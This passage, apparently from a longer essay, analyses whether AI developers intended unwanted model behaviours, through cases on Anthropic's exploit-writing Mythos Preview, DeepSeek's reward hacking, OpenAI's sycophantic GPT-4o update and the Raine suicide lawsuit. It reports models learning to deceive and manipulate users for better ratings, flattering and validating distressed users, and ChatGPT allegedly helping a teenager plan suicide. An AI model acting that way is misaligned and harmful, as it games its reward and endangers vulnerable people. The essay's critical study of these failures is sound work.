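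The two claims are worth keeping apart because Anthropic had trained an earlier model in related skills. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a small research team at Anthropic worked on the model's ability to find flaws in code, repair them and test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team "deliberately avoided" improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. According to CyberScoop, the company acknowledged at the time that even the defensive skills were "dual-use", meaning that attackers could use them too.

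This shows that in 2025 Anthropic thought of exploitation as a separate skill and chose not to train it, which supports the claim that it wasn't aiming at that skill. It does not show that Anthropic used the same tasks to train Mythos Preview. The same choice also makes it harder to argue that nobody had considered the possibility of a model learning exploitation. Anthropic had worked directly on finding flaws, which an attacker must do before exploiting them.

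### Did earlier models give warning?

Results from earlier models suggest that Anthropic could have predicted the direction of the change much more easily than its size. The security company Irregular found in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* that Sonnet 4.5 failed most hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. CyberInsider's *Claude AI finds 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks of testing* reports that by late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in a test of models' ability to reproduce known flaws.

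Models were slower to become good at writing attacks than at finding flaws. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's two successes would have greatly underestimated this result. But Anthropic had written in March that Opus 4.6 was "currently" far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which suggests it may not have expected the gap to last.

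*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) contains evidence for both a sudden jump in ability and a continuing trend. It calls Mythos Preview's ability a "step-change", and reports that on one large set of known flaws the model succeeded on 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It also reports tests of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The simulated sums that Anthropic's models could steal had been doubling every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5, and have doubled every 0.7 months since. That looks more like an accelerating trend than a sudden jump, although the updated test contains only 12 attacks and a single large one can change the total substantially. The UK's AI Security Institute, in a passage included in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, likewise called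 the model a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving".

Steady progress can also look like a jump when a task has many parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working attack requires ten steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes about 0.6% of attacks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%. A developer who measures only finished attacks sees almost no success with the first model and frequent success with the second. Measuring the steps separately gives earlier warning. One of the newer tests that Cheng and colleagues describe does this by dividing an attack into 16 abilities. On that test, Opus 4.6 had already made some progress on the intermediate steps. But the test came out only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so this is partly hindsight.

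A careful developer in early 2026 would therefore have expected the next model to be better at writing attacks and would have tested for it, as Anthropic did. The developer might still reasonably have been surprised by the size of the improvement.

### Hoping that something will emerge

DeepSeek aimed for better reasoning by whatever means training might find, and self-checking was one of them. It made self-checking a specific goal for R1 only after seeing the behaviour. Its position was much like that of a publisher who runs a competition for new novelists. She intends to find a good novel, but not any particular one, since she hasn't read the entries yet. If she then reads the winner and prints it, she does intend to publish that book, and can't say that it merely emerged from the competition.

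Someone who pursues a general aim does not intend everything that results. The publisher did not intend to receive plagiarised entries, although her prize attracted them. Similarly, DeepSeek's hope for new reasoning strategies is not evidence that it wanted R1-Zero's reward hacking. But such a hope does give a developer reason to look for unwelcome strategies too, because it is relying on training to produce strategies it can't list in advance.

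Mythos Preview is harder to classify because skill at writing attacks is so close to what Anthropic did want, which was better programming. If the first were simply part of the second, Anthropic would have aimed at both. Opus 4.6 is evidence that they are separate skills, at least at its level of ability, since it was good at finding and repairing flaws but almost always failed to exploit them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends on whether Anthropic would still have trained the model if the skill at attacks were going to appear even without that training. It almost certainly would have, for the sake of the programming, so under this definition the programming was intended and the skill at attacks was a side effect.

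The ability was at least partly wanted, however. Anthropic's partners were to use the model to secure important software, and a working attack is strong proof that a flaw needs repair. Anthropic put the ability to use once it knew of it, so "emerged" describes where the ability came from but not the company's attitude to it after that point.

### The two cases on the five questions

DeepSeek aimed at better reasoning in general, and rewarded right answers in the required format. It already knew that a flawed reward can go wrong, and had avoided using AI models to judge reasoning tasks because they are easy to exploit. When it discovered that R1-Zero checked its own work, a result it had hoped for, DeepSeek made self-checking an aim and cultivated it. It penalised the model's language mixing, a side effect that it had not sought but could have foreseen from the training data. DeepSeek released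 the R1 models publicly, with a warning that R1 might still mix languages when users wrote in anything other than Chinese or English.

Anthropic aimed to improve its model's programming, reasoning and autonomy, and there is no good evidence that it aimed to improve the model's skill in writing attacks. The public evidence is weakest on whether training rewarded anything close to that skill, and settling the question would require the company's own task lists. Anthropic knew from earlier models that the skill was likely to improve. When it found how far the skill had improved, it kept the model available to its partners but held back a general release. This fits a foreseeable side effect that Anthropic then accepted and used under restrictions.

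## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. People soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that it had not intended the flattery. But some of its testers had told it before the release that something about the model seemed wrong, so how we judge OpenAI depends largely on how it interpreted that warning.

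Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which includes both flattery and agreement with people who are mistaken or in a bad state. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### A new reward from users

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. The company wrote that it had wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second account, on 2 May, explained what focusing on short-term feedback had meant.

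OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. During reinforcement learning, it scores each answer on several rewards, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how it wants its models to behave), and whether users like it. One of the April changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what this primary reward measured. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

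Some invented numbers show how changes that look harmless individually can do this. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w in the total and the primary reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.3 − 0.7w.

A change that gives the ratings a weight of 0.25 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.125. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.5 and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. Anyone who tested each change separately would have found the honest answer ahead both times.

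OpenAI had been training on users' approval for some time. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) linked GPT-4o's sycophancy to an internal shift towards relying on users' feedback. The blogger ziyunli, in a post of the same title, reproduces passages in which people involved in the training said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method.

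### What a thumbs-up measures

A user can rate an answer seconds after reading it. Someone who asks whether to put her savings into a café knows at once whether the reply was pleasant, but it may take her a year to find out whether the advice was good, and by then nobody will ask her to change her rating. A mistaken user is also badly placed to rate a correction, because she has to accept it before she can see that it helped. Ratings do carry some information, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they are least reliable when the user's own judgement is the problem.

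Researchers had documented this well before April 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to mistakes when a user questioned them, and that they repeated users' errors. It also examined the human comparisons that developers train on, and concluded that their bias towards sycophantic answers was probably part of the cause. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem.

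Flattery can do harm in subtler ways than praising a bad business plan. *Position* (2026) describes conversations in which frightened users told a chatbot about their increasingly detached view of reality. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations, and the users came to treat its support as part of the evidence that they were right.

Return visits are also a doubtful sign of benefit. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study of 981 daily ChatGPT users, part of research that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in autumn 2024. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way,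 a company can't infer from daily use that its product is doing people good.

### Good numbers and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI's "offline" tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and track their ratings, choices between paired answers and usage patterns. But the A/B tests measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the model. A model trained to win users' approval ought to do well on such tests whether or not it deserves that approval, so the good result was weak evidence of the model's quality. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

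The remaining check was what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the quantitative results, and it released the model because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, working with a team at the Times, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Staff came to call the standout HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway, then returned to GG, the late March version, after the complaints. Some of these claims are much better supported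 than others.

| Claim in the Times investigation | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The rate at which users returned had become an important measure by April 2025 | The reporters, in their own words; Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described on the record how OpenAI began tracking usage in 2023 |
| Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily | Four unnamed employees; OpenAI confirms that users liked the model |
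| Model Behavior said that HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team; OpenAI confirms that some testers felt this |
| Model Behavior set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| OpenAI went back to GG and no further because it wanted to keep gains in maths, science and coding | The reporters, without a stated source |

The claim about the Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the people who decided on the release. The distinction between tone and sycophancy matters because OpenAI had told its model to avoid sycophancy, while an objection to tone can be a matter of taste.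 The dated messages from the channel would show what staff had raised before the release.

### Did OpenAI want ChatGPT to flatter?

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that many participants saw sycophancy as a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, while others attributed it to the training process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the Times investigation suggests that OpenAI systematically optimised ChatGPT for retention. The investigation's evidence indicates only that managers considered return rates when they compared finished versions, not that training rewarded the model for bringing users back.

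OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return, because this shows whether ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". In Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír?* (2026), the AI specialist Enrique Cortés-Rello says there is no evidence that developers design models to keep people hooked. He attributes the flattery to the training text, which reflects how much people like to please one another. That may explain why models flatter at all, but not why ChatGPT began to flatter so much more after one update.

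There are better reasons to doubt that flattery was an aim. As Fortune pointed out at the time, the Model Spec already said that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". After users complained, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday. No published evidence shows anyone at the company asking for more flattery, or rejecting a change because it would have reduced flattery. An investigator applying Bratman's marks of intention would look for this kind of evidence. A critic can answer that rules are easy to write and that OpenAI acted under public pressure. Both points are fair, but they only weaken the evidence against an aim, without providing evidence that OpenAI had one.

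The critics could make a subtler argument. OpenAI certainly wanted people to come back, and flattery may have been why they did. Flattery would then have been a means, as the children's deaths were for Terror Bomber, but only if managers understood this link and chose HH because of it. According to the Times, teams at OpenAI worked out after the release that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Before the release, managers had a popular model and a complaint about its manner, and nothing on the public record shows that they thought its manner made it popular.

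### The goblins

A harmless episode at the same company shows that a reward is weak evidence of what anyone wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff looked for the cause.

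"Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest. OpenAI had created a reward to encourage Nerdy's playful style. When staff compared answers to the same task, they found that the reward tended to give higher scores to those with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, which nobody had noticed before.

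OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Some high-scoring playful answers mentioned goblins, the model began to mention them more often, and OpenAI then used some of the model's answers for fine-tuning. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its programming tool.

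It is hard to see a commercial reason for OpenAI to want its models to mention goblins. The company wanted playfulness and unknowingly rewarded this verbal tic along with it. The flattery could have come about in the same way, from a wish for a more intuitive personality. But the parallel only partly excuses OpenAI, because published papers had warned that the kind of reward it added in April could cause sycophancy, while none had warned about goblins.

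### What OpenAI was willing to accept

OpenAI may have foreseen the flattery and accepted it for the sake of engagement, without seeking it. The company admits that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". According to the Wall Street Journal passages that ziyunli quotes, some staff had warned that overusing signals from users could make the model unsafe. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders also received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

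OpenAI's defence is that it had only "subjective flags" against several good measurements. Any large company that releases a product overrules somebody, and one tester's unease would be a poor reason to stop. But the defence is weaker here because OpenAI used vibe checks to catch what the automated tests and live comparisons might miss. OpenAI seems to have accepted a risk that something was wrong with the model's personality in exchange for a more popular model. Whether it knowingly accepted flattery depends on who had seen the disputed Slack discussion.

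OpenAI's choice of a replacement is stronger evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", although they had some very good parts. The Times identifies GG as one of those updates. If it is also right about why OpenAI stopped at GG, the company knowingly kept a milder form of the fault to keep the improvements in maths, science and coding. This is close to the invented coding release described earlier, in which a company puts up with flattery to get better programming. OpenAI's two accounts say the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour, which was presumably true compared with HH, but neither mentions that Altman had criticised more than one update. OpenAI also said that it was testing further fixes.

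OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, The Decoder reports. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, according to Fortune. By then, plaintiffs had filed 13 lawsuits alleging harm to ChatGPT users. OpenAI officially attributed the retirement to declining traffic, but the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

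### An oversight that others had warned about

OpenAI mostly attributed the problem to oversight, writing "We didn't catch this before launch". It had no release test for sycophancy, so it could not have ignored a bad result from one. It was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this part of its release checks.

The Times reports that some AI experts found the missing test astounding. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was talking about the general risk of training chatbots to keep people coming back, which had concerned her since 2020, when an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to provide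 artificial companions. Her remark therefore doesn't show that anyone predicted what HH would do.

OpenAI could fairly reply that the research showed the likely direction of the effect but not its size, and that nobody could have known in advance that this combination of changes would make the model too flattering. But that uncertainty was a reason to measure the effect. A careful developer whose own rules prohibited flattery would have tested for it before giving users' approval more weight. A company can also accept a risk and then, through oversight, fail to find out how serious it is.

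### New release rules and later models

In its May account, OpenAI committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was staff impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. The first commitment could have allowed the testers' unease to stop HH, although someone would still have had to judge their concerns serious enough.

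OpenAI continued to pursue engagement and rely on user feedback. In October 2025, according to four employees with access to its Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. About two months later, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. That could be reasonable if the new tests work, but OpenAI was again relying on the kind of reward that had gone wrong in April.

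Later models seem to flatter less. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gives OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. It also reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These two studies are more independent than OpenAI's figure, but they concern the most dangerous forms of agreement and may be weak evidence about everyday flattery.

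TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes an informal trial from September 2026. A journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied, "I agree with part of that". When the journalist expressed the opposite opinion in a new conversation, the reply began, "Broadly, yes." This looks like a slight bias towards agreeing with the user, though ChatGPT may have judged the second opinion to be better supported. When the journalist claimed 15 years' experience in technology journalism and said that AI writing is usually easy to identify, ChatGPT gave some credit for the experience but still disputed the claim.

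### The April update on the five questions

OpenAI wanted a more intuitive personality and a product that people would return to, and no public evidence shows that it wanted the model to flatter users. Training rewarded users' approval, which flattery can win. The company knew beforehand that sycophancy was a risk, and its testers had told it that the model felt off, though it disputes that they identified sycophancy as the problem. It released the update because users liked it. When the complaints came, it began withdrawing the update within three days, but it went back to an earlier version that its chief executive also considered too sycophantic. The release of the update looks like a failure to test for a foreseeable fault, while the sycophancy that remained in the earlier version looks like an accepted side effect.

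## OpenAI's written rules and the Raine lawsuit

The Model Spec's rule against flattery counted in OpenAI's favour over the April 2025 update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that month, use the document against the company, alleging that OpenAI rewrote its rules on self-harm to keep people like their son talking to ChatGPT. How much either argument proves depends on what the document shows about OpenAI's wishes and how much it influenced the model.

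### What a specification is evidence of

OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) on 8 May 2024. The company wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents used in training. It planned to give the text to researchers and data labellers, the people who prepare and compare sample answers for reinforcement learning. *Introducing the Model Spec*, the announcement, added that OpenAI would explore how far models could learn from the text directly. So a sentence in the Spec could affect ChatGPT only indirectly. Labellers had to interpret it and apply it to examples, and the resulting reward had to compete with others, such as the one based on thumbs-up ratings in April 2025.

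OpenAI wrote in the 12 February 2025 revision of its *Model Spec* (2025) that the public text was "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", but that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The company was stating what behaviour it wanted while admitting that training had not yet fully produced it.

The Spec needs to be read with care even as evidence of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals in the introductions to the February version and the October 2025 *Model Spec*. A company with that goal has good reason to publish a ban on bad behaviour whether or not it works hard to enforce the ban. It has much less reason to publish an instruction that will embarrass it later, so an instruction of that kind, such as the one the Raines rely on, is better evidence of what it wanted.

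Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in its present form in January 2026. It describes at length the character and conduct Anthropic wants. It relies more on judgement, with the reasons explained, than on rules, though it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says it uses the document in training, so the text is more closely linked to the model than OpenAI's first draft was. But it says its training methods are imperfect and parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the description. It has promised to report such differences, for instance in its system cards.

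### How far models comply

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published guidelines. They took more than 100 statements from the guidelines, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developers' own models to judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. The test is fairly lenient, because a model's answers should at least pass when a model from the same developer judges them.

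Some failures originate in the written rules themselves. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve models scenarios in which two reasonable principles conflicted. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models differed significantly. Frequent violations of the Model Spec by OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely in the scenarios where the twelve models disagreed most. A developer that leaves a conflict unresolved in its rules can't be sure how training will resolve it.

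Compliance seems to be improving. *How well do models follow their constitutions?* (2026) divided Anthropic's constitution into about 200 testable requirements and used an automated tester to hold conversations designed to provoke violations. The violation rate was about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 2% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the tester was trying to cause failures, these figures do not measure how often violations happen in ordinary use. The newer model was also better in other respects, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement.

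OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5, released that August. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard. Still, the August model's 23% failure rate shows how far a model could fall short of a rule that its developer had published and was testing.

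A violation of the Spec is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI wanted the violation, and ChatGPT may have done something the Spec recommends for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

### What the Raines allege

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, written by his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, he began confiding in it about anxiety and then about suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out an update that it then withdrew because it made ChatGPT too flattering.

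His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. At first, they mainly accused the company of rushing. They allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, that this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test it. Someone who rushes out a product this way may be reckless about what it does without wanting it to cause harm.

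In October the Raines added a history of OpenAI's rules. The wording of those rules matters, because the lawyers' summaries are not always accurate.

| Rules in force | Requests for help with self-harm | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to May 2024, as quoted in the complaint | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that" | The quoted passage has no separate instruction |
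| Model Spec of May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec of February 2025 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm"; always advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger | Be supportive, gently suggest further support where appropriate, and/or give crisis resources; "never change or quit the conversation" |

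The Raines say that the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion" of suicide, but the passage they quote is narrower. It appears under a heading about users who request inappropriate content, and a teenager who says he feels suicidal is not obviously requesting content that promotes or depicts self-harm. Still, the rule made refusal the standard response when it applied, and the quoted passage gave labellers no other response for someone in crisis.

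OpenAI changed this in the May 2024 Spec, which asked the assistant to stay and listen. The Raines call the result an "unresolvable contradiction", because ChatGPT had to continue the conversation while avoiding encouraging self-harm. On paper, OpenAI did resolve it, because the ban on encouraging self-harm was a rule that neither users nor outside developers could override, while the instruction to stay was only a default. The passage on mental health also referred readers back to the ban. A person can follow both instructions, as crisis counsellors do when they keep callers talking without helping them to die.

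The lawyers' account is least reliable on the February 2025 revision. In a press sheet, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they said that OpenAI had "downgraded" the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care in risky situations. But the February Spec contains a separate section headed "Do not encourage self-harm", at the platform level, the highest of its four levels of authority. In one example, a user asks for painless ways to commit suicide. In the approved answer, the model declines, expresses sympathy and gives a crisis line. The Spec marks an answer that begins to list methods as a violation.

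In the complaint itself, Edelson PC quotes the ban and argues that OpenAI knew it was ineffective. The lawyers also correctly point out that self-harm was missing from the February list of "disallowed content", which included sexual content involving minors. OpenAI had put self-harm under a heading about risky situations instead, but this did not change the ban's standing. The ban had not been in a list with that name in the May 2024 draft either, where it appeared beside the rule on dangerous information.

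### From recklessness to intention

According to the press sheet, the new history "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". But the original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* and the amended one list the same seven claims: strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, unfair competition, wrongful death, and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate. Neither strict liability nor negligence requires proof that OpenAI intended harm. Intent could matter more for punitive damages, although California also allows these for conscious disregard of other people's safety.

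The new argument relies on timing and motive. OpenAI dropped the refusal rule five days before launching GPT-4o, which the Raines allege it designed to make people psychologically dependent. They name features such as memory that is on by default, humanlike language, flattery and constant availability. They say OpenAI removed refusals because these interrupted conversations and reduced use. OpenAI then went further in the same direction in February 2025, and Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The *Raine v. OpenAI* press sheet adds that the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

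Finally, the lawyers say that the February Spec contains a three-step script (acknowledge the emotion, reassure the user, and continue the conversation) and that ChatGPT's messages matched it. When Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves for his death, ChatGPT allegedly sympathised, told him that he did not owe them survival, and offered to help him write them a letter.

If the complaint presents these messages accurately, the resemblance in tone is real. But the February Spec contains no instruction to tell a suicidal person that he owes nobody his survival, and an offer to help with a suicide note is hard to describe as anything but enabling self-harm. By OpenAI's written standard, this was a serious violation. The Raines could reply that training may have taught the model the warm and persistent manner thoroughly and the ban on enabling self-harm poorly. Settling that would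 require evidence about the training data and rewards, which the Spec does not provide.

OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Spec in its current form, so GPT-4o as launched five days later can't have been trained on that text, though it may have been trained on the older documents behind it. The publication of a new version on 12 February 2025 doesn't show that OpenAI retrained GPT-4o on the new wording in time to affect Adam's conversations. His use may have increased because he was becoming more distressed or was already becoming attached to ChatGPT. The figures for one user aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

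### What OpenAI says

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. Futurism quotes its alternative argument that, if there was a cause, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* says that OpenAI cited several of its terms of use, including one that forbids anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* mentions another, which bans using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

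According to press accounts of the filing, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he first used it, and that he had got round its safety measures. It said that GPT-4o had gone through mental health testing before its release.

The claim about the 100 referrals is the most relevant to intention. If it is true, training had produced some of the behaviour that OpenAI's rules required, which is hard to explain if the company didn't care whether users found help. It doesn't settle the matter, because ChatGPT can give a crisis line in one response and discuss suicide methods in the next. The Raines say that the instruction never to quit the conversation undercut the referrals, and that ChatGPT gave no warning in some conversations. Only the full chat logs would show how often each happened, and in what order.

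The word "unforeseeable" is much harder to defend. OpenAI's first *Model Spec* contained examples about advice on committing suicide and about a user admitting to suicidal thoughts. Whoever wrote these had foreseen that suicidal people would talk to ChatGPT and that some would ask it for methods. A ban in the terms of use also suggests foresight, since companies seldom prohibit things they haven't imagined. OpenAI may mean that it couldn't foresee something more specific, such as a boy getting around particular safeguards over several months. Defendants also commonly list every available defence in their answer to a lawsuit, so the word may reflect legal caution more than what the company believed.

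OpenAI could also defend the rule change on its merits. In one of the February Spec's examples, a user says he might kill himself, and ChatGPT replies that it is uncomfortable and proposes another topic. The Spec marks this reply as a violation. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop ChatGPT from brushing off people in distress, which a flat "I can't answer that" may well do.

Experts might still disagree with the rule. The same example also treats as a violation an answer that begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and gives a hotline number. But according to the Edelson PC complaint, a group of clinicians recommended a very similar response in September 2025, in which ChatGPT immediately says it is not human and can't provide the support the person needs, and refers them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. OpenAI had considered a response close to this and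 rejected it, which is evidence that it deliberately chose, possibly badly, how to treat people in crisis. This evidence does not show whether OpenAI made the choice for their sake or to keep them using the product.

### What the rule change can and cannot show

The Raines write that the May 2024 revision "was intentional." This is true in the sense that people at OpenAI chose and approved the new wording. The company wanted ChatGPT to stay in conversations with distressed users. That does not settle whether it also wanted users to become dependent, as the Raines allege, and they do not allege that it wanted anybody to die. OpenAI passes Sargeant's test here, since it would surely have preferred long conversations that did no harm.

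To show that OpenAI meant to make users dependent, the Raines would need evidence of why it made the change. Drafts or messages that mention lost usage as a reason for ending refusals would be strong evidence. So would a training reward for keeping distressed users talking, or a decision to reject a safer version because people used it less. No such evidence is public. Altman denied the motive in an October 2025 post, which said ChatGPT would become more humanlike again for users who want that, "not because we are usage-maxxing". He had an obvious reason to deny it, just as OpenAI had an obvious reason to state its ban on self-harm.

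There is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI accepted a known danger in long conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The complaint also cites the GPT-5 system card, published that month, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a test with several rounds of conversation.

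Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer to one in a thousand messages about self-harm (an invented figure), independently each time. The chance of at least one such answer is about 1% over ten messages and 26% over 300. An instruction never to end the conversation therefore increases the risk, however firmly another rule prohibits the dangerous answer. OpenAI could have worked this out in May 2024. It could also have written an exception to end or redirect a conversation after repeated signs of danger, which the Raines allege its systems could already detect.

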